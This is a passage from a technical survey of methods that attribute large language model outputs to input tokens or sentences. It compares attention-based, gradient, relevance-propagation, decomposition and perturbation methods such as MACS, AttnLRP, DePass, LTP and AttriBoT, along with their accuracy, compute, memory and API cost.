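Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, give other reasons why rollout produces diffuse scores. Signals from distant tokens weaken over many layers, hidden states at different positions become more alike, and attention spreads out as texts get longer. Because rollout adds up every path, it accumulates many weak signals. They tested how highly rollout ranked the words of the answer in 350 question-and-passage pairs given to Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, rollout scored 0.147, hardly better than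 random scores, which got 0.113.

Their own method, the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS), looks for input tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer. For each generated token, it works as follows:

1. In each head, take the attention from the current position to every input token. Spread the attention that went to earlier generated tokens evenly over the input tokens.
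2. For each input token $j$ in each layer $l$, keep only the largest weight in any head, $m'_{l,j}$.
3. Raise small values with a floor: $m_{l,j}=\alpha m'_{l,j}+(1-\alpha)$, with $\alpha=0.8$.
4. Multiply over the layers, $C_j=\prod_l m_{l,j}$, and express each result as a number of standard deviations from the mean over the input tokens.

The multiplication strongly favours tokens that receive consistent attention. Suppose one token gets a weight of 0.9 in one layer and none in the other 31, while another gets 0.1 in all 32. The second token scores about 10,000 times higher before step 4 standardizes the results. MACS can therefore miss an answer that one head in one layer retrieves. An attention sink receives strong attention almost everywhere, so it should score near the top. The test by Lan and colleagues avoided much of this problem because it scored only the passage tokens, excluding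 special tokens and instructions.

MACS scored 0.601 on this test, compared with 0.565 for AttnLRP, a gradient-like method described below, and 0.315 for AtMan. Replacing the maximum over heads with an average reduced the score to 0.570, and omitting the floor reduced it to 0.546. But for each question, Lan and colleagues counted only the generated token at which a method ranked the answer words best. A user who does not already know the answer cannot identify that token. For MACS, it came before the model began to write the answer in 97.68% of cases, which suggests that the model attends to the relevant words in advance. A method can also score well by finding the answer in the passage, whether or not the model relied on it. In a separate test that hid tokens from the model in order of their scores, MACS and AttnLRP did about equally well.

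### Gradients and saturation

Attention scores do not depend on which output the user wants to explain, except through the choice of position. Gradients do, because the backward pass starts from the target score. Let $f(x)$ be the target score and $x_j$ the embedding of token $j$. The plain gradient method scores the token by the length of its gradient, $\lVert\nabla_{x_j}f\rVert$. Gradient times input instead uses

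$$s_j=x_j\cdot\nabla_{x_j}f(x).$$

This is a signed, linear estimate of how far the target score would fall if $x_j$ shrank to zero, whereas the length has no sign.

We can compare this estimate with leave-one-out using the earlier example with two relevant sources. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). If the answer needs both sources, we can use $f=x_1x_2$. With both present, gradient times input gives each source a score of 1, the same as leave-one-out. If the answer needs only one of them, we can use $f=\min(1,x_1+x_2)$. This function is flat when both sources are present, so both gradients are zero and the scores again match leave-one-out. This flatness is called *saturation*, and it occurs because the sources provide more evidence than the model needs, so slightly less makes no difference.

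The final softmax function saturates too. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1-p$, so a token the model predicts with probability 0.999 produces gradients about 500 times smaller than one with probability 0.5. Oh and Schuler (2023) warn in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* that gradients therefore systematically underestimate importance when a model is confident. For a single response token, this does not change the ranking, because every source's gradient shrinks by the same factor. But the total over a whole response mostly reflects the tokens the model was unsure about. Using the logit as the target score avoids this kind of saturation.

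Gradients can also be noisy. The function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ is almost a straight line, and moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises it by about 1. But its slope swings between −9 and 11, so the gradient at any one point is a poor estimate of the overall change. Deep networks can have similar small ripples. SmoothGrad reduces this problem by averaging the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, but this requires altered inputs.

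### Averaging gradients along a path

For a baseline $x'$ and the real input $x$, integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, gives token $j$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_j}f\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt .$$

The scores satisfy *completeness*, meaning they add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference in target score between the input and the baseline. In practice, the method approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Comparing the scores' total with the actual difference shows how accurate the approximation is, and Nguyen used this check to find the large discrepancies in a mixture-of-experts model.

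Averaging helps with saturation because the path starts where the function is not yet flat. For $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so each source gets 1/2. Each source also gets 1/2 for $x_1x_2$, and both results match the Shapley values in the earlier table.

The agreement comes from the symmetry of these two functions. The function $x_1x_2^2$ gives the same outputs as $x_1x_2$ for every combination of present and absent sources, so the Shapley values are still 1/2 and 1/2, but integrated gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3. Its scores depend on how the model responds to partially present sources, which never occur in real text. Completeness does not prevent this because it fixes only the sum of the scores. The scores also depend on the baseline.

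### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output, usually a logit, and divides it among the inputs of the last layer. It then divides each of those shares among the inputs of the layer before, and so on down to the embeddings. The shares are called *relevance*, and the aim is to keep their total constant from layer to layer. In a linear layer, where output $j$ is a sum of terms $x_iw_{ij}$, each input receives relevance in proportion to its term:

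$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kw_{kj}+\varepsilon}\,R_j .$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by almost zero. An activation function, which transforms a single number, passes relevance back unchanged. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers need new rules for products, such as attention weight times value vector, and for normalization layers. The best-known set of such rules, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), changes the treatment of three operations.

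For a product $ab$, gradient times input attributes $ab$ to each factor, so the total is twice the product's value. AttnLRP attributes $ab/2$ to each. In attention, this splits the attribution equally between the value vector, which carries the content, and the attention weight, which controls where the content comes from.

**Softmax.** Every attention weight depends on the raw scores of all positions, so relevance cannot simply pass straight through, as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) explains. AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the function by a straight line. If $a_j$ is the attention weight that comes from raw score $h_j$, and $R'_j$ is the relevance of that weight, the raw score receives

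$$R_j=h_j\Bigl(R'_j-a_j\sum_k R'_k\Bigr).$$

The bracket is zero when relevance is proportional to the attention weights. This happens when all positions have equally useful values, so that shifting attention between them would not affect the output. A raw score gets relevance only when the value at its position is more or less useful than the average.

Normalization layers divide each hidden state by its overall size, so doubling the hidden state doesn't change the output. Gradient times input therefore sums to zero across the layer, and the relevance would disappear. To prevent this, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged.

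All of this can be computed in one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the result as the input times a modified gradient, in which altered local rules replace the true derivatives. Achtibat and colleagues reported that their scores were more faithful than those from existing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

Under the halving rule for products, attributions depend on the order of multiplication. If a program computes the product of $q$, $k$ and $v$ by multiplying $q$ and $k$ first, $v$ gets half of the relevance and the others get a quarter each. If it multiplies $k$ and $v$ first, $q$ gets half. Two programs that compute the same function can thus produce different attributions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes an older variant, CP-LRP, which avoids this problem in attention by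 sending all the relevance to the values and none through the attention weights. But if a word in the question matters only because it directs attention to the right sentence, CP-LRP gives it no credit. *Revisiting LRP* finds that earlier versions for transformers also lose some of the relevance because they ignore the encoding of token positions.

### HETA adds curvature and masking

When a gradient is zero, the function may still bend. At $x=0$, for example, $x^2$ has no slope, but any step in either direction increases it. *HETA* uses the second derivatives of the log-probability, which form a matrix called the Hessian, to detect such effects. Its score for the influence of token $i$ on the output is

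$$M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ combines attention rollout with the sizes of the value vectors. $S_i$ estimates the curvature with respect to the token's embedding, using random vectors to avoid building the full Hessian. $I_i$ measures how much the model's output distribution changes when the token is masked. This requires running the model on an altered input for every token, which makes HETA a perturbation-based method. The reported experiments set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

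The curvature term captures less than its description suggests. HETA illustrates a vanishing gradient with $\log(1+e^z)$ at very negative $z$, but the second derivative vanishes there too. At $z=-10$, both derivatives are about 0.000045. The estimate of $S_i$ also uses only the curvature within a single token's embedding, so it leaves out interactions between tokens. In $f=x_1x_2$, all of the curvature comes from the interaction, so $S_i$ would be zero for both sources. When a prediction is saturated or depends on a combination of sources, HETA must rely mostly on the masking term, which has the usual weaknesses of leave-one-out. The factor $M_i$ can then shrink a large masking effect if little attention leads from the token to the output.

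The reported results for HETA are hard to interpret. On one test with GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 and the closest competitor 2.05, where higher scores mean that perturbing the text according to the attribution scores has the expected effect. In another test, each passage combined an irrelevant story with the text that contained the answer. The score is the share of attribution on the relevant words minus the share on the story, after all shares are scaled to add up to one. For a method such as HETA, whose attribution scores are never negative, the result cannot exceed 1. The reported values are between 4.25 and 5.10, so they do not match the published definition.

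### Splitting the hidden states by token

Decomposition methods divide every hidden state into parts, one for each input token, and carry the parts through the network. Oh and Schuler showed how to do this for the whole of an autoregressive language model. They write the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ as

$$x_{l,i}=\sum_{k\le i}x_{l,i,k}+b_{l,i},$$

where $x_{l,i,k}$ is the part that comes from token $k$, and $b_{l,i}$ collects constants that belong to no token.

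At the start, each position contains only the part for its own token. The method then processes all parts in each layer using numbers from the normal forward pass:

1. Normalization divides every part by the size of the full hidden state.
2. Attention moves the parts between positions using the recorded attention weights.
3. The feedforward block replaces each activation function with its tangent line at the recorded value. The slope applies to every part, and the intercept goes into $b$.

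After the last layer, the parts add up to the exact hidden state and, once multiplied by the output matrix, to the exact logits. To score token $k$, Oh and Schuler subtract its part from the logits, reapply the softmax, and measure the drop in the log-probability of the next word. This resembles leave-one-out but needs only one forward pass.

The tokens' shares sum exactly to the output, but a token's share may not match the effect of removing it. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Token 1 contributes 3 to the input and token 2 contributes −2, so the neuron outputs 1. The tangent at that point has a slope of 1, so the tokens get shares of 3 and −2. Removing token 2 would raise the output from 1 to 3, which matches its share. Removing token 1 would lower the output from 1 to 0, a change of only 1, although its share is 3. Removing a token from a real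 prompt would also change the attention weights, which the decomposition keeps fixed.

Oh and Schuler compared their scores with other measures on OPT-125M, a small model, using news and other texts. The scores correlated weakly with attention weights and gradient lengths. Attention weights matched best in the first layer, where each position still contains only its own token. The choice of measure therefore matters, though this comparison cannot determine which one is right. They also found that the tokens with the most influence on a prediction were mainly words that often occur with the predicted word, followed by words linked to it by grammar or by reference to the same person or thing.

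*DePass* follows the same plan but handles the feedforward block differently. For each neuron, it computes how strongly each token's part activates that neuron and uses a softmax over the tokens to divide the neuron's output. The parts still add up exactly. In the example above, token 1 gets 0.993 and token 2 gets 0.007, so token 2's negative influence has become a small positive one. Tokens with no influence on the neuron also get a share. If the text has 100 such tokens and one token that contributes 3, that one token gets only about a sixth of the output.

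On short factual prompts and a test of pronoun-like references with Llama-2-13b-chat, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking those chosen by attention or gradient methods. When only the top-ranked tokens were kept, no method was clearly best. These results come from the DePass paper itself.

Decomposed hidden states can also explain things other than the output. DePass trained a linear classifier to detect untruthfulness in hidden states and traced its signal back to input tokens. Llama-2-7b-chat answered 57.5% of one set of factual questions correctly, but only 10.2% when the prompt included a false statement. Masking the tokens DePass identified raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that masked the same number of tokens. The earlier method did better for two Qwen2 models on a multiple-choice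 dataset.

### Carrying the target backwards

DePass carries a separate part for each token through the whole network, so its computation grows with the number of tokens. But once the attention weights and activations are fixed, the network is a chain of matrix multiplications, which can be evaluated from either end. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts with the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and carries it backwards through the layers to get one vector $t_j$ for each input position. The score of token $j$ is the dot product $x_j\cdot t_j$.

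Working backward through the model, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) divides credit equally between content and control. In attention, half goes through the value vectors and a quarter each through the queries and keys, the two sets of vectors that determine the attention weights. In the feedforward block, half goes through the numbers that carry content and half through the gate that scales them. LTP borrows AttnLRP's treatment of softmax, so it is closely related to relevance propagation as well as to DePass.

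Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token, then repeated the test keeping only the highest-ranked tokens. The total in the table, where higher is better, is the average probability with the top tokens kept minus the average with them removed, in percentage points, over different numbers of tokens.

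| Method | Short factual prompts (Known 1000) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2.0) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
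| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP has the highest total on all three datasets. Its lead is clearest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words and can point in both directions. On questions about a passage, it is only 2.38 points ahead of mean attention. Mean attention is slightly better there at finding tokens whose removal hurts the prediction, and LTP's lead comes from the test that keeps only the top tokens. On the same questions, the plain gradient does worse than random, and rollout does much worse than mean attention, which it was meant to improve on.

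These results come from the developers of LTP and from a single run, so small differences deserve little weight. In a separate test of how to divide credit between content and control, the balanced version of LTP scored 38.26 on film reviews with the same model, eight points more than in the main comparison. Content alone scored 27.44 and control alone 6.54, which supports using both. The paper's tables contain exceptions to its claim that the methods rank in the same order on other models. Mean attention beat LTP on film reviews with Llama-2-7B-Chat, by 31.85 to 26.32, and DePass beat LTP on short factual prompts with Qwen3-4B, by 20.50 to 15.83. The comparison of input tokens omits all perturbation-based methods and AttnLRP, the method most similar to LTP.

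LTP's scores do not add up to the target logit, because its treatment of softmax loses some credit in each layer. On 200 factual prompts, the gap averaged 0.73 times the size of the logit. For gradient times input, it averaged 1.01 times, about what it would be if the scores added up to zero.

Both LTP and DePass explain a logit, which is not always a good substitute for a probability. If a token raises the logits of all possible next tokens by 2, its score is 2 even though no probability changes. Oh and Schuler's score would be zero, because they apply the softmax function again after subtracting the token's part. A source may also help by making competing answers less likely, which a score based only on the target's logit does not capture. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave attributing probabilities to future work.

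## Computing cost, memory and access

The amount of computation a perturbation-based method needs depends on how many ablations it runs, while most perturbation-free methods need one forward pass and at most one backward pass, regardless of the number of sources.

### Counting the passes

For a context with $n$ sources, the methods need the following numbers of passes to explain one target score.

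| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ | 0 |
| Each source alone | $n$ | 0 |
| Surrogate model fitted to $m$ ablations | $m$ | 0 |
| Shapley values from $s$ shuffles | $s(n-1)+2$ | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 0 |
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients with $k$ points | $k$ | $k$ |
| Attention weights | 1 | 0 |

The extra pass in leave-one-out is for the intact context. The formula for sampled Shapley values counts the empty and full contexts only once each, because every shuffle starts with the empty context and ends with the full one. Exact Shapley values for 100 sentences would take about $10^{30}$ passes.

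The user chooses $m$, and estimates of how large it must be vary widely. Deiseroth and colleagues ruled out LIME and SHAP for large language models because they expected the methods to need several hundred thousand forward passes. ContextCite, which scores whole sentences and assumes that few of them matter, used 32 passes for the 98 sentences about Antarctica.

Each ablation takes only one pass because the response already exists and the model can process all of its tokens in parallel. Generating a new response is slower, since the model needs each token before it can start on the next. Methods that compare the texts of responses have to generate a new one for every ablation.

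The table understates the computation gradient methods need when the user wants a separate explanation for each part of a response. An ablated run gives the probability of every response token, so leave-one-out can explain 100 response tokens separately with the same $n+1$ passes for $n$ sources. A gradient method needs a new backward pass for each token it explains. With 100 sources and 100 response tokens, both approaches need 101 passes. Attention weights need no extra passes, because each response position has its own set.

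A method that needs few passes can still require a lot of computation. The decomposition methods use a single forward pass, but that pass carries a separate part for every token.

### A context of 10,000 tokens

The amount of computation depends on the length of each run as well as the number of runs. If a context has 10,000 tokens in 100 sentences of equal length, leave-one-out processes 9,900 tokens in each of 100 runs, or 990,000 in total. A random ablation that keeps about half the sentences processes about 5,000 tokens per run. These counts exclude the question, the response and the run on the intact context.

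| Method | Runs | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, 5 shuffles | 495 | 2,475,000 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 990,000 |
| Leave-one-out with a cached prefix | 100 | 495,000 |
| Surrogate model, 32 half-ablations | 32 | about 160,000 |
| Each sentence alone | 100 | 10,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 | 500,000 forward and 500,000 backward |
| Gradient | 1 | 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward |

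A backward pass that computes gradients for the input but not for the model's weights takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Integrated gradients with 50 points therefore takes about as much arithmetic as leave-one-out here. With the 200 points that Nguyen used, it would take four times as much.

The table's 10,000 tokens for scoring each sentence alone exclude the question and the response, which the model must also process every time. If these total 250 tokens, they add 25,000 tokens. The same addition increases the leave-one-out count by only 2.5%.

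*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the standard estimate that a model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ operations per token. This estimate leaves out the comparison of every token with all earlier ones in the attention blocks, which grows with the square of the context length. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B and a context of 10,000 tokens, that comparison adds roughly a sixth to the estimate.

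### Why the cache works only up to the deleted sentence

Language models store, or *cache*, the key and value vectors for each position in every layer. These vectors depend only on that position and earlier ones, so if two inputs begin with the same text, the model can reuse the cached vectors for that part.

When leave-one-out deletes sentence 40, the cached vectors for the first 39 sentences stay the same. The hidden states for later sentences contain information from sentence 40, so the model must recompute them. Those sentences also move to earlier positions, which changes their position encoding. The share of the context that the model must reprocess therefore ranges from all of it, when the first sentence is deleted, to none, when the last one is. The average is half, which reduces the total in the example from 990,000 to 495,000 tokens.

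Caching gives the same scores apart from small rounding errors. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured a speedup of only about 1.6 times, compared with 2 in theory. One reason may be that the response comes after every deleted sentence, so the model has to process it again in every run. Caching also saves a smaller share of the comparisons between tokens, because the model must recompute the later tokens, which have the most earlier tokens to compare with. In the example, the cache avoids only about a third of those comparisons.

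Caching saves little computation for random ablations. When each sentence has a one-half chance of being kept, the first deletion comes after one sentence on average, so there is little earlier text to reuse. A surrogate with 32 of these ablations still processes only a third as many tokens as leave-one-out with caching, compared with a sixth as many if neither method used caching.

### Memory

A forward pass can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. If a layer computes the product $ab$, its gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$ and its gradient with respect to $b$ is $a$, so both numbers must be available when the backward pass reaches that layer. The backward pass also needs the attention weights, the value vectors they multiply, and the inputs to every activation function.

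The forward-pass results kept for the backward pass take up a lot of memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, the feedforward block produces vectors of 14,336 numbers at each position. With 10,000 tokens, keeping one such vector per token in each of the 32 layers takes about 9 GB at 16 bits per number, and the backward pass needs several. By comparison, the model's weights take 16 GB. Software can save memory by keeping only some of the results and recomputing the others during the backward pass, which adds roughly one more forward pass of computation.

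Deiseroth and colleagues measured this difference for AtMan, which weakens the attention to one token at a time and needs only forward passes. They tested it on models of up to 34 billion parameters, using one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory and inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens. AtMan's memory use stayed close to that of a plain forward pass and grew only slightly with input length. They compared it with a method by Chefer and colleagues that combines attention weights with gradients, which needed more than twice as much memory and ran out on the larger models and longer inputs. Gradient times input used the least memory of the gradient methods they considered, but it still added more than 50% and also failed in the tests up to 34 billion parameters. Their implementation of integrated gradients mostly ran out of memory.

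AtMan saved memory but took more time. It needed one to three seconds of total computing time to explain an image of 144 tokens in a prompt of about 165, which was about ten times as long as the method by Chefer and colleagues took. The ablations are independent, so they can run in parallel on several GPUs or in batches on one. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation, and larger batches use up some of the memory that AtMan saved.

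The failures at 34 billion parameters are partly due to the GPU's limited memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone take 68 of the 80 GB, so any method that needs another 12 GB will fail. Deiseroth and colleagues also ran the published code for the competing methods mostly unchanged, though they tried to reduce the memory use of Chefer and colleagues' method. Someone with a second GPU could run the gradient methods on the same model. The extra memory is a more lasting problem for long contexts because it grows with every token.

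Attribution methods that read attention weights can need a lot of memory. A context of 10,000 tokens has 100 million pairs of positions, so in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, storing a weight for every pair would take about 205 GB at 16 bits. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention avoid this by processing the text in blocks. For each block, they compute raw scores and add the weighted value vectors to a running result, keeping only that result and the running total that softmax needs. They never write the full set of weights to the GPU's main memory, so an attribution method can't read them afterwards.

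An attribution method can recompute the attention weights it needs from the stored keys. Averaging attention requires only the weights at the positions from which the model predicted the response, and these weights take about 2 GB for a 100-token response. Attention rollout requires the weights at every position, but it can process one layer at a time and discard each matrix after multiplying it into the result.

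### Fewer runs, shorter contexts and smaller models

AttriBoT combines caching with several approximations to make leave-one-out practical for large models. The first approximation is hierarchical and deletes whole paragraphs one at a time, keeps those with the largest effects, joins them into a shorter context, and runs leave-one-out on its sentences.

Suppose the 100 sentences in the example form ten paragraphs of ten sentences, and AttriBoT keeps two paragraphs. The first round takes ten runs of 9,000 tokens and the second takes 20 runs of 1,900 tokens, for a total of 128,000 tokens instead of 990,000. Caching halves this to 64,000.

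This works if deleting a paragraph has about the same effect as the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences separately. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested this with Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two. But the shorter context can change the scores. If two paragraphs both contain the answer and AttriBoT keeps only one, the sentence with the answer in that paragraph becomes essential and gets a high score, although its leave-one-out score in the full text is near zero.

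The second approximation uses a smaller *proxy model* from the same family as the large model. The large model writes the response, and the proxy measures how probable that response is after each deletion, so the proxy doesn't need to be able to write it. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a one-billion-parameter model.

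A more cautious version uses the proxy only to discard sources it scores as unimportant, then scores the rest with the large model. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of the sentences with exceptionally large effects on the large model. The other 15% are discarded before the large model does any scoring.

The savings multiply when the methods are combined. In the example, using caching, hierarchy and an 8-billion-parameter proxy together would cut the arithmetic by a factor of about 135 compared with plain leave-one-out on the 70-billion-parameter model. In the reported experiments, the fastest combinations were more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the response.

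AttriBoT reproduced leave-one-out better than attention weights, gradient norms or the similarity between source and response, and it matched ContextCite with much less computation. But Liu, Kandpal and Raffel judged every method by how well it found the sources with exceptionally high leave-one-out scores, which suits methods that approximate leave-one-out. ContextCite estimates something else, so its disagreements with leave-one-out are not necessarily errors.

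The high correlations between models also come from questions with clear evidence in the text, where any competent model will depend on the sentence that contains the answer. If the large model misreads a sentence and the small one does not, the proxy will miss the dependence the user wants to find.

### Estimating every deletion from the intact prompt

AttriBoT has no guarantee of accuracy. Liaw and colleagues prove one for their sketching method. Let $w_i$ be the suppression weight of source $i$, and let $\phi(w)$ be the target score. If $e_i$ stands for switching off only source $i$ (so that $w_i=1$), then

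$$\phi(e_i)=\phi(0)+\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i}+\frac12\frac{\partial^2\phi}{\partial w_i^2}+\frac16\frac{\partial^3\phi}{\partial w_i^3}+\cdots ,$$

with all derivatives taken at the intact prompt, where every weight is 0. The first derivative alone can be badly wrong. If $\phi=(1-w)^2$, the target score falls from 1 to 0 when the source is switched off. The first derivative is −2, so it predicts a final score of −1. The second-order term adds 1 and gives the right answer.

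A single backward pass gives the first derivative for every source. The second derivatives form a matrix $H$, and the formula needs only its diagonal entries $H_{ii}$, but computing them one by one would take about as many passes as leave-one-out. The sketching method instead draws a random vector $g$ and computes how the whole gradient changes in that direction, which gives the product $Hg$. In simplified form, the estimate for source $i$ is

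$$g_i\,(Hg)_i=H_{ii}\,g_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}H_{ij}\,g_i g_j .$$

The entries of $g$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum averages to zero and the first term averages to $H_{ii}$. One random direction therefore gives an estimate for every source at once. The errors come from the terms $H_{ij}$, which measure interactions between sources. Liaw and colleagues use complex random numbers so that the same method works for higher derivatives. They combine estimates from several directions, discarding the most extreme ones, and then do the exact runs for the least certain sources.

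Let $T^{(r)}$ contain all the coefficients of order $r$ in the expansion, including those for interactions, and let $\|T^{(r)}\|_F$ be the square root of the sum of their squares. The *stability* assumption is that

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every $B>0$ and every order $r\geq 1$, where $\alpha(B)$ is a bound that does not depend on $r$. The coefficients must therefore shrink quickly as the order rises. Under this assumption, with a constant probability such as 99%, the method estimates all $n$ leave-one-out values with an error of at most $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$. The number of calls to the model is of order

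$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

The second expression doesn't contain $n$, so for a fixed $\varepsilon$ the number of calls stops growing once the prompt is long enough. But the error stays the same only if $\alpha(4)$ doesn't grow with the prompt. The sum of squares includes every source and every interaction, and a longer prompt adds more of both. Assuming that $\alpha(4)$ stays constant is plausible when most of the added text hardly affects the response, but much less plausible when the evidence is spread over the whole document.

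The constants are also large. With the settings in the proof, the method requires about 19,500 calls for an error level of $\varepsilon=1/16$ and a 99% chance of success. Exact leave-one-out would need fewer calls for any prompt with fewer sources than that. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, so the method may need far fewer calls in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this.

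Each call in the sketching method is either an exact run with one source switched off or a computation that carries higher derivatives through both the forward and the backward pass. To compute derivatives up to order $N$, the derivative computation replaces every number with a polynomial of about $N$ coefficients, so its memory use grows in proportion to $N$ and its running time slightly faster. Comparing the number of calls with the number of forward passes in leave-one-out therefore understates the time and memory the sketching method needs.

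Liaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the number of calls up to a constant factor. They consider quadratic functions $\phi(w)=w^\top Aw$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix with unknown entries and the leave-one-out values are its diagonal entries. Each call reveals only the products of $A$ with one or two vectors, and no algorithm can recover the whole diagonal accurately from fewer such products. The bound applies to algorithms that access the model only through values, gradients and directional derivatives. An algorithm that used the structure of the transformer could still need fewer calls.

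The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and one prompt with 12 short passages. The seventh described a ceramic coating that turns blue when heated, and the question was what colour it turns. The method first made an exact measurement of the effect of deleting this passage, because it had the largest gradient. It then used eight random directions to estimate the effects of the other 11, and Liaw and colleagues repeated this in 128 trials. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, as stability requires. The estimates also varied less than those of an earlier sketching approach that used the same number of random directions.

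The experiment did not test the two most important claims. Since the method handled the seventh passage separately, the falling coefficients apply only to the 11 irrelevant passages. The experiment also used a single prompt, so it cannot show whether $\alpha(4)$ stays the same as prompts get longer. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that 12 exact runs may be faster at this size.

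### What a closed model allows

Companies that sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API) usually keep its weights private. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | What the user can see | Methods that work |
|---|---|---|
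| White-box | Gradients, attention weights and hidden states | All |
| Gray-box | Log-probabilities | Leave-one-out, ContextCite, LIME, SHAP |
| Black-box | Text only | The same methods with a text-based score |

AtMan and the sketching method need white-box access because both change the attention computation. Gray-box access is enough only if the API can score a response the user supplies. Some APIs return probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated. If the model writes something different after an ablation, the user does not learn how probable the original response would have been.

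A user who sees only the output text also has to repeat runs or turn off random sampling to separate the effect of an ablation from chance, because the model's wording may vary between runs on the same input.

In *Towards Budget-Friendly Model-Agnostic Explanation Generation for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2025) estimated that using LIME to explain one prediction by GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, would cost $12.50. They assumed about 5,000 altered inputs of 1,000 tokens each, at $2.50 per million input tokens.

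Most of that price comes from using 5,000 samples. At the same rate, leave-one-out on the 10,000-token context would cost about $2.48, and 32 half-ablations about $0.40. If the API returned only text and each new response had 200 tokens, leave-one-out would cost another $0.20, since output tokens cost $10 per million. These amounts are small for one explanation but not for a service that explains thousands of answers a day.

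Liu, Yu and Zhang suggest explaining a cheap open model and using the result for an expensive one. They tested how well LIME's linear formula predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered inputs. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a formula fitted to Qwen2.5-7B was 97% as accurate as one fitted to GPT-4o. For multiple-choice questions, a formula fitted to the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was only 64% as accurate. This rose to 83% when they left out questions that the two models answered differently. That filter is sensible, but it removes the cases where the expensive model behaves unusually and an explanation would be most useful.

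For generated answers, researchers masked the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how much GPT-4o's output changed. Explanations from Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 12.5% higher than explanations from GPT-4o itself. Either the scores are noisy or an explanation can score well by finding words that would matter to any model. Both are more probable than a tiny model revealing more about GPT-4o than GPT-4o does.

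Rezaee and colleagues query the closed model only to collect training data, so explanations need no further access to it. They use its responses to train a small network to judge which prompt sentences and response sentences belong together. A second network learns from the first to select the prompt sentences that matter for a given response sentence. Training takes 20,000 queries. In their comparison, LIME uses 1,000 queries for each prompt of about 15 sentences, so it reaches the same total after 20 prompts.

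The comparison depends on LIME using 1,000 queries per prompt. Leave-one-out needs only 16 for a prompt of 15 sentences, so compared with it, the training would break even after 1,250 prompts. The trained network also learns which sentences tend to go together and does not test what happens when one is missing. Rezaee and colleagues checked its choices on biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts. They measured how much of the original sentence's log-probability remained when the model saw only the selected facts, and subtracted how much remained when it saw only the others. A perfect selection would score 1. The trained network scored 0.124, LIME with text-only access 0.421, and a simple program that matched words between the facts and the response 0.725. Word matching has an advantage here because the biographies repeat the facts almost verbatim. When they measured whether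 the newly written biography still implied the original sentence, the trained network scored 0.108, LIME 0.131 and word matching 0.060.

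## Altered inputs unlike the training data

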